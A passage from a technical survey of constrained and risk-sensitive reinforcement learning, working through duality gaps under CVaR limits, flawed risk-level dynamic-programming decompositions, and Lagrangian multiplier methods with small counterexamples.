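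This does not remove the nonconvexity in η. The nonconvexity also affects Haskell and Jain's 2015 linear-programming method, which, according to the reward-redistribution paper, has to solve a nonconvex problem through a sequence of linear approximations.

### Averaging before measuring risk

Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), in *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*, prove zero-gap theorems with the threshold left inside the dual. A functional programme asks for the best function from observations to actions. Theirs involves a single decision, and rewards and costs may be arbitrary nonconvex functions of the action. In the current version of the paper, the observations have two parts, H and U. The model first averages the cost over U for each value of H,

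F(H) = E[cost | H],

and then applies a convex risk measure, such as CVaR, to F(H). The theorem requires Slater's condition and a decomposable set of policies, meaning that the agent may follow one policy on any event and another policy elsewhere. It also requires the distribution of U given H to be nonatomic: once H is known, no single value of U may have positive probability.

We can test the theorem on the one-step example by letting the agent see a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and play B if the number is below q. The result depends on whether this random number belongs to U or to H.

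If the coin is U, the model averages over it before taking the CVaR. The averaged cost is the constant q, so its CVaR is also q, and the limit of 0.5 allows q = 0.5. The agent then earns 0.5, which equals the dual value, so the gap is zero.

If the coin is H, the CVaR applies to the actual cost of 0 or 1. The limit then requires q ≤ 0.05, and the gap is 0.45 as before. Nothing remains to average, so U is effectively a constant. All its probability is on one value, which violates the nonatomicity condition.

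Continuous randomness therefore rules out a gap only if, after conditioning on everything over which the model measures risk, there is still a continuous random quantity that the agent can act on and that the model averages out. A coin toss is not enough, even when the model averages over it. With a fair coin and a limit of 0.4, an agent whose action depends only on the toss can achieve an averaged cost of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only 0 meets the limit, so the agent earns nothing, while the dual value is 0.4.

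The proof explains why averaging helps. Take two policies and a weight m. For each value of H, one can divide the values of U into two groups and follow the first policy on one group and the second policy on the other, so that the averaged costs satisfy

F(H) = mF₁(H) + (1 − m)F₂(H).

This averages the costs in each scenario, not their probability distributions. A convex risk measure of F is then at most the weighted average of the risks of F₁ and F₂. Mixing policies does not guarantee this inequality for CVaR. If U affects only the choice of action, the division is easy because the averaged cost is linear in the action probabilities. If U also affects rewards and costs, the division has to work for every value of H at once. Lyapunov's convexity theorem handles only finitely many such requirements, so Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis use an infinite-dimensional extension that Kingman and Robertson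 published in 1968.

A second theorem weakens the decomposability requirement. If the risks change continuously with the policy, the policy class only needs to contain policies arbitrarily close to any combination of two of its members. Continuous and smooth policies meet this condition, as does a particular class of neural networks of fixed size, for which the gap is exactly zero. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis caution that computing with these networks may be impractical.

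### An earlier claim without averaging

The nonatomicity condition was weaker in earlier work. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2023), in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning*, restate the theorem as it then appeared in their 2022 paper. The model applies the risk measure directly to the cost, without averaging, and the only condition on the randomness is that H has a nonatomic distribution. The one-step example with a continuous coin appears to contradict this version of the theorem, since it has a decomposable policy set and satisfies Slater's condition but still has a gap of 0.45.

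The current version of the 2022 paper contains a counterexample of its own. (The text seems to date from 2026, since it describes the 1968 theorem as 58 years old.) The agent sees two independent uniform numbers and chooses a number p between 0 and 1, with

reward p − kp(1 − p) and cost p + kp(1 − p),

where k is at least 2. The choices p = 0 and p = 1 are A and B, and everything in between has a lower reward and a higher cost than a random choice between them. In the notation used here, Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis report an optimum of δκ, a dual value of κ and a gap of κ(1 − δ), the same as in the one-step example.

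The paper omits the proof, which is as follows. Any p with a positive reward costs at least 1, and no reward exceeds 1. The CVaR limit allows costs of 1 or more with probability at most δκ, so no policy earns more than δκ. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian is at most κ, because reward never exceeds cost and mean cost never exceeds CVaR. The Lagrangian equals κλ if the policy always chooses 0 and 1 − λ(1 − κ) if it always chooses 1, so no multiplier gives a bound below κ.

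This example meets every condition of the theorem as the 2023 paper states it, so that version cannot hold for CVaR. The error carries over to the paper's applications, where a model predicts a label from features and the constraint limits the CVaR, across features, of the expected loss given the features. A loss that depends on the prediction in the same way as the cost above produces the same gap. Averaging over labels does not remove it, because the model never sees the label and so cannot use it to randomize its prediction.

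Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis also co-wrote the paper on optimized certainty equivalents. Their counterexample, repeated at every step with discounting, shows that the answer to that paper's open question is no, as does the repeated choice between A and B. Sampling from the occupancy measure includes the agent's own random choices, which the per-step CVaR does not average out.

### When averaging makes sense

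Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis take their main example from wireless communication. The strength of a radio link changes slowly as users move past buildings and quickly as signals interfere. A transmitter encodes its data over many of the quick changes, so users experience the average rate. Here U is the quick variation and H is the slow one, and measuring risk only across H is reasonable.

The same averaging understates the risk for a single robot that tosses a coin between a safe plan and a dangerous one. In the one-step example, it permits a coin toss whose actual cost has a CVaR of twice the limit. The duality gap is zero for the averaged constraint, but that constraint no longer limits the risk of an individual run.

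The theorem can be extended to a full MDP by adding a single uniform draw U before the first step. Treating all the random disturbances of a run as the observation would not work, because decomposability would let the agent's first action depend on disturbances that have not happened yet. Let H be all the disturbances after U, and suppose their distribution does not depend on the agent's actions. The agent can then use U to mix whole policies, so the cost in each scenario, averaged over U, is the weighted average of the policies' costs. With Slater's condition, the gap is zero.

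The resulting constraint averages the cost over the agent's draw of a policy, then limits the CVaR of that average across scenarios. It would suit an operator who cares about the average cost of a large fleet in bad weather, where all the vehicles face the same weather but each draws its own policy.

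## Splitting CVaR by risk level: a separate source of error

The threshold formula lets an agent minimise CVaR by tracking a budget, but the budget can take any value. A popular alternative tracks the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1. It relies on the dual representation of CVaR, which involves no Lagrange multiplier. The method can give a wrong answer even when the agent minimises CVaR without any constraint.

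### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

Imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of a policy's outcomes by multiplying each one by a weight ξ between 0 and 1/δ, provided that the new probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the highest expected cost the adversary can produce:

CVaR(C) = max over ξ of E[ξC], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/δ and E[ξ] = 1.

The adversary does best by giving the maximum weight to the worst fraction δ of outcomes and no weight to the rest, which yields the mean of the tail. This agrees with the threshold formula. For any threshold η and any permitted ξ,

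E[ξC] = η + E[ξ(C − η)] ≤ η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ,

and the two sides are equal when η is the quantile and ξ is the adversary's best choice.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, interpret this as protection against modelling errors. Their adversary changes the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any run cannot exceed 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, an adversary who doubles the probability of one bad transition can raise the probability of the rest of that run by at most a factor of 5. A policy with a low CVaR therefore has a low expected cost under every modelling error within this limit.

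### A dynamic programme over risk levels

The adversary can also choose the weights one step at a time. Let y(s′) be the share of runs through the next state s′ that the adversary counts in the worst fraction δ. For a fixed policy,

δ CVaR_δ(C) = max over y of Σ p(s′) y(s′) CVaR_{y(s′)}(C | s′), with Σ p(s′) y(s′) = δ,

where the subscript on CVaR is the tail fraction. The share y(s′) is the new risk level, and the adversary can split it again at the next step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues take this decomposition from Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, and extend it from evaluating a policy to finding one by minimising over actions at each state and risk level:

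V(s, y) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ max over ξ of Σ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

Because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, the same kind of grid works for any problem. The paper interpolates yV(s, y) between grid points and gives an error bound that goes to zero as the grid becomes finer. It also claims that a single computation finds the optimal policy for every tail fraction and starting state.

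In the paper's experiment, a vehicle crossed a map with 3,312 states, and the risk level was discretised into 21 grid points. The experiment tested two policies, one computed for δ = 0.11 and one that minimised expected cost, on maps with slightly displaced obstacles. The δ = 0.11 policy failed in 5 of 400 runs and the other in more than 120. On successful runs, the δ = 0.11 policy's cost was about 4% higher. This shows that the method produces cautious policies, but the experiment did not compare their CVaR with an independently computed minimum.

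### A counterexample with two actions

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the 2015 programme can be wrong no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and δ = 0.5. They use rewards, which we convert to costs by subtracting each from 100. In state 1, action a₁ costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, while a₂ always costs 100. In state 2, the only action costs 90.

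If the adversary counts a share y of the runs through state 1, it must count a share 1 − y of those through state 2. The table gives the resulting average cost.

| Share y counted in state 1 | Agent plays a₁ | Agent plays a₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Highest over all shares | 114 | 100 | 96 |

The agent must choose a policy before CVaR is evaluated at the worst share for that policy. The lowest attainable CVaR is therefore 100, from always playing a₂. The programme instead lets the agent choose the action after seeing y, so it returns 96, which no policy achieves. (In the original rewards, the two values are 0 and 4.) A finer grid only brings the computed value closer to 96. The error in the 2015 proof is an induction step that moves the minimum over policies outside the adversary's maximum without justification.

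Randomising does not remove the difference here, although it would in many two-player games. CVaR includes the agent's own randomisation in the risk, so playing a₁ on a tenth of visits to state 1 gives a CVaR of 101.4, which is worse than always playing a₂. If the adversary could not reweight that random choice, the worst expected cost would be 96. The concavity of CVaR under mixing, which causes the Lagrangian gap, also prevents randomisation from closing this one.

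*Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) uses the same kind of recursion and states as a theorem that it gives the optimal CVaR. The error matters for safety because, in the counterexample, the recursion would indicate that some policy meets a CVaR limit of 98 when none does.

The programme can also return the wrong policy. In a second example by Hau and colleagues, again with δ = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states, state 1 has three actions. Subtracting each reward from 600 to express it as a loss, a₁ gives a loss of 1,200 with probability 0.25 and otherwise zero, a₂ always gives 600, and a₃ gives 700 or 200 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a loss of 400. The programme returns a value of 500 and selects a₁ or a₂, both of which have a CVaR of 600. It does not select the best action, a₃, which has a CVaR of 550,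 at any risk level. Hau and colleagues show that changing the size of a₁'s payoffs can make the suboptimality arbitrarily large.

### Why quantiles can be split

Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition works for the quantile. The total cost exceeds d with probability at most δ exactly when one can divide δ among the next states so that each state's probability of exceeding d stays within its share. The quantile is therefore a minimum over ways of dividing δ. The agent also minimises, and the order of two minimisations does not matter. With CVaR, the agent minimises while the adversary maximises, so the order can change the result.

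Hau and colleagues also examine entropic value-at-risk, a more cautious measure that limits the adversary's changes by their relative entropy. A published decomposition of this measure is wrong even for a fixed policy. Their corrected version works for evaluating policies but not for optimising them.

### Two evaluations of the same policy

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examine why the programme goes wrong by studying how it evaluates policies. The policies it considers are deterministic and choose actions based on the current state and risk level. Godbout and Durand work with rewards, so they describe evaluation as two minimisation problems over an adversary's weights. For costs, both become maximisation problems.

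The first problem gives the policy's true CVaR. It fixes the actions the policy takes and lets the adversary choose a weight for each complete run. The second problem gives the programme's value. The adversary chooses a weight for each transition, and these weights also set the risk levels that the policy's actions depend on. Shifting weight towards a state raises the risk level there, which can make the policy switch to a better action. The policy cannot switch like this when it runs, because the programme has already fixed the risk level for each history.

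Multiplying the optimal transition weights along each run gives permitted weights for complete runs, so the programme's value cannot exceed the true CVaR. This correspondence holds only for transition weights that leave the policy's actual actions unchanged, not for all transition weights as the paper states, but that is enough for the bound. Godbout and Durand call the difference between the two values the CVaR evaluation gap.

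The gap is zero exactly when, for some worst-case weighting of complete runs, one can assign a risk level to every partial history so that three consistency constraints hold:

1. The level starts at δ and ends at δ times the weight of the complete run.
2. At each step, the level equals the average of the levels at the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities.
3. At the assigned level, the policy chooses the action it actually takes.

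The first two constraints make the level at any point equal to the share of runs from there that belong to the worst fraction δ. The third requires the policy to choose the same action at this true share as at the share the programme assigned.

In the three-action example, the programme's policy plays a₁ in state 1 if the risk level is above 0.5 and a₂ otherwise. The programme assigns a level of 0.5 to both states, so the policy plays a₂. Its value is 500, the average of 600 and 400. But the runs through state 1 now make up the entire worst half, so the true level there is 1, and at that level the policy would play a₁. The constraints conflict, and the evaluation gap is 100.

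Some policies of this kind have no gap. Godbout and Durand give one that plays a₃ at levels of 0.5 and above and a₂ below. The worst half of its runs consists of all those that cost 700 and half of those that cost 400, so the true level in state 1 is 0.5, the same as in the programme. Both evaluations give 550, the true optimum. Solving the programme nevertheless selects the other policy, because that policy's incorrect value of 500 is lower. Minimising the computed value therefore favours policies whose computed value understates their risk.

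A policy that ignores the risk level has no evaluation gap, because it satisfies the third constraint automatically. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent version without a gap. They also have no general way to detect a gap without computing the policy's true CVaR separately.

### One policy for every tail fraction

Godbout and Durand also use the three-action example to refute the claim that one policy over states and risk levels can be optimal for every initial δ. The table gives each action's CVaR and the true risk level in state 1 when the agent takes the best action.

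| δ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Best action | True level in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 800 | 600 | 700 | a₂ | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 600 | 550 | a₃ | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 467 | 533 | 500 | a₁ | 0.5 |

A single policy would have to play all three actions at the same state and risk level. Randomising among them would not help, since each δ has a single best action and mixing in the others raises the CVaR. This limitation comes from using the risk level as a state variable, so a better algorithm that uses the same variable cannot remove it. Godbout and Durand recommend finding a separate policy for each δ of interest, and compare this to the threshold method.

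The threshold method can cover every δ with one policy if the state includes the remaining budget, because the agent can choose a different starting budget for each δ. In the example, the optimal starting budgets for the three values of δ are 600, 400 and 0, and the corresponding actions are a₂, a₃ and a₁, respectively.

Hau and colleagues note that the threshold method also avoids the error in the 2015 programme. The method minimises over both the policy and the threshold, so the two minimisations can be done in either order. In their two-action counterexample, a threshold of 90 gives the correct values, 114 for a₁ and 100 for a₂.

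### Using the decomposition inside a Lagrangian method

The evaluation gap and the Lagrangian gap can occur separately. The counterexamples by Hau and colleagues have no constraint and therefore no multiplier. The one-step choice between A and B has a Lagrangian gap under a CVaR limit, but it has no later states to split the risk among.

A constrained method can have both a Lagrangian gap and an error from splitting CVaR. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014), for example, puts a multiplier on a CVaR limit, so the agent has to solve a problem with a CVaR term for each λ. The paper uses policy gradients, but solving this inner problem with the risk-level programme instead could understate the CVaR. In the reward-maximising form used here, the computed Lagrangian maximum would then be too high. The bound would still be valid, but its distance from the true optimum would be the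 Lagrangian gap plus the splitting error.

The error from splitting can appear even when the Lagrangian gap is zero. Suppose that in the two-action counterexample only a₁ earns a reward, which is 1, and CVaR may be at most 107. If the agent plays a₁ in state 1 with probability m, its expected reward is 0.5m and its CVaR is 100 + 14m. The constraint allows m to be at most 0.5, so P = 0.25. The exact dual value is also 0.25, because a₁ and a₂ share the threshold 90. Splitting by risk level raises the computed dual value to 0.325.

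If the limit is 98, no policy is feasible, and the exact bound falls to −∞ as λ increases. The version that splits by risk level has a minimum of 0.1 at λ = 0.025, so it does not show that the problem is infeasible.

The constrained method of Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues uses a threshold, so it avoids the splitting error but still has the Lagrangian gap.

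## What a policy found with a Lagrangian multiplier guarantees

The dual value D is an upper bound on the reward that any permitted policy can earn. A user also needs a policy, and the obvious candidate is one that maximises the Lagrangian at the multiplier the algorithm found. Even in the one-step example, this candidate can fail to solve the constrained problem when D equals the true optimum P, and can solve it when D exceeds P.

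### Everett's theorem

Let G(π) be the quantity that the constraint limits, such as an expected cost, a failure probability or a CVaR, and let b be its limit. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) applies multipliers to maximising any function over any set of choices, without assuming derivatives or convexity. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) restates Everett's main theorem. For policies, the theorem is that if π̂ maximises V(π) − λG(π) for some λ ≥ 0, then π̂ earns the most reward of all policies with G(π) ≤ G(π̂).

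No policy π with G(π) ≤ G(π̂) earns more reward than π̂, because π̂ maximises V − λG. The penalty λG(π) is no larger than λG(π̂), so if π also earned more reward, its value of V − λG would exceed the maximum.

Every maximiser therefore solves some constrained problem exactly, but the limit in that problem is G(π̂), which may not be the limit b the user wants. Under a CVaR limit in the one-step example, multipliers below 1 select B, which is optimal for a limit of 1, and multipliers above 1 select A, which is optimal for a limit of 0. At 1, A and B tie and every other policy does worse, so no multiplier gives a solution for a limit between 0 and 1. Under a limit on expected cost, however, every q is a maximiser at a multiplier of 1, so that multiplier gives a solution for every limit from 0 to 1.

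Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, though he conceded that it may find none. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”* (1965) disputes the label. It argues that in simple cases with a nonconvex objective, each fixed-multiplier problem is easy to solve, but there seems to be no way to combine the solutions into a reasonable approximation. This objection is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the constraint limits that some multiplier reaches.

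Brooks and Geoffrion show that π̂ solves the original problem if it maximises the Lagrangian at λ and either G(π̂) = b, or λ = 0 and G(π̂) ≤ b. These conditions hold exactly when π̂ and λ form a saddle point of the Lagrangian. The penalty term is then zero, so V(π̂) = g(λ) and the duality gap is therefore zero.

### What a bound and a feasible policy prove together

For any maximiser π̂ at multiplier λ,

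V(π̂) = g(λ) + λ(G(π̂) − b).

If π̂ is feasible, its reward is at most λ(b − G(π̂)) below the true optimum P, because P ≤ g(λ). If π̂ violates the constraint, its reward is at least D plus λ times the violation. It therefore earns at least as much as the true optimum, so a high reward can be a sign of violation, and one has to report violation and lost reward separately.

Shapiro (1977) notes in *A Survey of Lagrangean Techniques for Discrete Optimization* that maximisers are useful when constraints are soft, since the user may accept whatever level a maximiser reaches.

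A feasible policy π′ gives a bound even if it maximises nothing:

V(π′) ≤ P ≤ D ≤ g(λ).

The difference g(λ) − V(π′) is the sum of three errors: the reward that π′ loses, the duality gap, and the error from using a suboptimal multiplier. It is an upper bound on each error but does not show how large each one is. Under the CVaR limit of 0.5, "always A" earns 0 and the dual bound is 0.5. Of that difference, 0.05 is lost reward and 0.45 is the duality gap. Someone who knew only the reward and the bound could not tell whether to look for a better policy or a better bound.

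When there is a duality gap, Shapiro recommends either strengthening the dual problem or using branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Fixing the threshold η in the CVaR formula splits the problem this way, and under the conditions given earlier, each case has no gap.

The bound also requires the true maximum g(λ). A learning algorithm usually finds only an approximate maximiser, whose Lagrangian value may be below P. If such a policy meets the constraint with equality, its penalty term is zero and its Lagrangian value equals its reward, so the gap appears to be zero. For example, the policy q = 0.05 meets the CVaR limit with equality.

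### A zero gap can leave many candidates

With the limit of 0.5 on expected cost, the gap is zero and the optimal multiplier is 1. The Lagrangian is then 0.5 for every q, so every q maximises it. This includes the solution, q = 0.5, but also "always A", which earns no reward, and "always B", whose expected cost is twice the limit. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) warns against treating the constrained problem as an ordinary MDP with a fixed multiplier, even the optimal one.

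Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain what a zero gap does guarantee. Every solution π* of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ*, because

P = V(π*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ D = P.

If the Lagrangian has only one maximiser, it must be the solution of the constrained problem. But a finite MDP with a fixed multiplier always has a deterministic maximiser. If every solution of the constrained problem is randomised, this deterministic maximiser is not a solution, so there must be at least two maximisers.

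The method can also return an optimal policy when there is a duality gap, but the dual bound then does not prove that the policy is optimal. If the agent in the one-step example cannot randomise, the gap is 0.5, yet "always A" is optimal and maximises the Lagrangian at every multiplier of at least 1.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a monitoring task. An agent moves between three locations. From R₀ it can go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible at R₀. An agent that chooses each available action with probability 0.5 spends a third of its time at each location. This is optimal because the requirements for R₁ and R₂ leave at most a third of the time for R₀.

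The Lagrangian weights time at R₀ by 1, time at R₁ by λ₁ and time at R₂ by λ₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is half of the time, and too little time is left for R₁ and R₂. If one of them is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at the corresponding location forever. If they are equal and above 1, the agent has no reason to spend time at R₀. If both are 1, all locations are worth the same, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian.

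According to the paper's abstract, no linear combination of the rewards can induce the desired policy. More exactly, with weights of 1, that policy is optimal, but so is every other policy.

### A multiplier algorithm on the one-step example

Consider an algorithm that plays the maximiser, A or B, in each round and then updates the multiplier to

max(0, λ + α(G − b)),

where G is the constraint value of the action it has just played. Let the step size α be 0.3 and start at λ = 0.

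The first case is the chance constraint, which limits the probability of a cost above 0.5 to 0.1. Each round of B raises λ by 0.27, and each round of A lowers it by 0.03. The algorithm begins with four rounds of B, which raise λ to 1.08, and then three rounds of A, which lower it to 0.99. It then repeats a cycle in which one round of B raises λ to 1.26 and nine rounds of A bring it back to 0.99.

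No single round produces a policy that solves the problem. A satisfies the constraint but earns nothing, while B earns 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.9. At λ = 1 both have a Lagrangian value of 0.1, so maximizing the Lagrangian can return either one. Shrinking the step size α at a suitable rate makes λ converge to 1, but the policy still keeps switching between A and B.

The average over rounds does solve the problem. B takes up one round in ten of each cycle, and an agent that plays B with probability 0.1 is optimal. The reason is visible in the update rule. As long as λ stays positive, the average of G over T rounds exceeds the limit by exactly

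(λ_T − λ₀)/(αT),

where λ_T is the multiplier after T rounds. If λ stays bounded, this excess goes to zero. Convergence can be slow, because the average includes the initial rounds of B. After 1,007 rounds, B's share is still 10.3%. Giving the initial rounds zero weight corrects this.

Brooks and Geoffrion offer a more direct way to find the weights. They keep a list of the solutions found so far and solve a linear programme for the mixture that has the highest average reward while keeping the average constraint value within the limit. The programme's dual values give the next multiplier, and the procedure stops when no new solution improves the mixture. Once A and B are on the list, the linear programme immediately gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They remark that a user who accepts randomisation should have posed the problem in terms of mixtures from the start.

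Suppose the CVaR limit of 0.5 replaces the chance constraint. A has a CVaR of 0 and B has a CVaR of 1, so each round changes λ by 0.15. After seven rounds of B, λ reaches 1.05, and from then on A and B alternate.

| Over one cycle | Chance limit of 0.1 | CVaR limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds that play B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average constraint value of the rounds | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Constraint value of the mixture | 0.1 | 1 |
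| Reward of the mixture | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Best reward within the limit | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the CVaR case, the equal mixture of A and B has a CVaR of 1, twice the limit. This violation would not be visible in a training log, because the average CVaR equals the limit, the average reward equals the dual value, and the multiplier settles near 1. Brooks and Geoffrion's linear programme would return the same mixture.

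In this example, reducing B's weight to 0.05 repairs the mixture and gives the optimal policy. But in general the list may not contain the right policies. In the earlier example with a reward of c², it would contain only c = 0 and c = 1, whose best feasible mixture earns 0.05, a fifth of the optimum.

### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the controller. They add the multipliers λ to the state and train a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for every value of λ, which any standard learning algorithm can do. During deployment, the agent follows this policy for a fixed number of steps, compares the rewards it has collected with the requirements, updates λ and repeats.

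The multiplier acts as memory. As long as it stays positive, its change since the start equals the step size times the accumulated shortfall, so in the monitoring task it records how far behind the agent is on its visits to each location. Unlike a failure flag, which records an event within one run, the multiplier records performance relative to a long-run average.

Their main theorem covers long-run average rewards r₁, …, r_m with lower limits c₁, …, c_m. It assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and unbiased estimates of each policy's average rewards. The time averages then satisfy every limit with probability 1, and the expected average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where η is the step size and B bounds every |rᵢ − cᵢ|. However, the proof uses B to bound the whole vector of deviations, so if B only bounds each of the m deviations separately, the error bound should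 be mηB²/2.

On the three-location task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of ten steps each. At R₁, the agent switched between always leaving and always staying. It did not spend exactly a third of its time there in any of the rounds shown, but it did on average over all rounds. They also tested a primal-dual method, which improves the policy gradually while the multiplier changes. Its multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. This delay made the multiplier and the temporary violations grow larger than with the augmented state, where the policy for each λ is already available.

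In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. This is good evidence of feasibility but not of near-optimality, because the task had no reward to maximise beyond the four requirements.

The method suits tasks that continue for a long time or repeat often. A long-run average offers no protection for a single run. It also doesn't help with a CVaR limit across repeated runs, because alternating between A and B has the same CVaR as mixing them.

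### One policy to deploy

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) objects to mixtures on practical grounds, because the operator has to store every policy from training and the constraint holds only on average over the random draw. If the operator draws between A and B before each run, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, about a tenth of runs exceed the cost threshold. If the operator draws once and keeps the result, there is a 10% chance that every run exceeds it.

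For expected-cost limits, one can convert the mixture into a single memoryless policy. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) states that this should be done by averaging the occupancy measures. Averaging action probabilities instead lost reward in the go/stop task and violates the constraint in the monitoring task. Suppose the monitoring agent spends two-thirds of its rounds returning to R₀ as often as possible, with equal visits to R₁ and R₂, and a sixth of its rounds staying at each of R₁ and R₂. Its time is then split equally between the three locations. Averaging the action probabilities gives a policy that stays at R₁ with probability 1/6 and spends only 27% of its time at R₁. Averaging the occupancy measures gives a probability of 1/2, which is optimal.

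Either kind of averaging is hard with neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the average is over policies, not network parameters, and that finding a compact description of the averaged policy is itself a difficult problem.

Lu and colleagues avoid averaging policies by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for randomising. For each λ the maximiser is then unique, and it changes smoothly with λ. In the one-step example with a bonus of weight τ, the agent plays B with probability

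q = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)).

The chance limit of 0.1 holds with equality at λ = 1 + 2.2τ, so the final policy itself meets the limit. In the monitoring task, the bonus breaks the tie at weights of 1 in favour of equal action probabilities, which are optimal.

The bonus generally lowers the reward, so τ has to shrink with the desired accuracy ε. For finite discounted problems with expected-value constraints and a strictly feasible policy, Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy's lost reward and constraint violation are both of order ε. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes 1/ε² policy updates if the algorithm solves the problem accurately at each multiplier, or 1/ε^3.5 if it makes only one policy update per multiplier, after a good start. These results assume exact evaluation of each policy. They also allow a small violation, so a user with a strict limit should train with a slightly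 tighter one.

In the CVaR problem, even with an entropy bonus of weight τ, no multiplier λ makes the optimal policy, q = 0.05, maximise the Lagrangian. That policy is a local maximiser only if λ = (1 + 2.94τ)/10, and at that multiplier some policy that plays B at least half the time has a higher Lagrangian value, however large τ is.

### Checking the policy

The most important test is to measure the constraint on the policy that will actually run, with the same randomisation, memory and schedule of draws. Training averages are not a substitute, because they combine policies that the user may never deploy. For a 1% limit on the failure probability, 300 independent runs without a failure are reasonable evidence, since a policy that exceeds the limit would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. CVaR should be computed from the pooled costs of all runs, because averaging the CVaRs of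 separately trained policies can hide a violation, as it did in the alternation between A and B.

A claim of optimality should specify the policy class, because an agent with more memory may earn more than the dual bound for a smaller class. The example where an accident may happen before the junction shows this.

If the algorithm solves the Lagrangian problem exactly for each value of the multiplier λ, and λ grows without limit, then no policy in the class satisfies the constraint with slack. Much less follows if λ settles. In the one-step example, λ settles near 1 under both the chance limit and the CVaR limit, but the policy in any given round may still be "always B".
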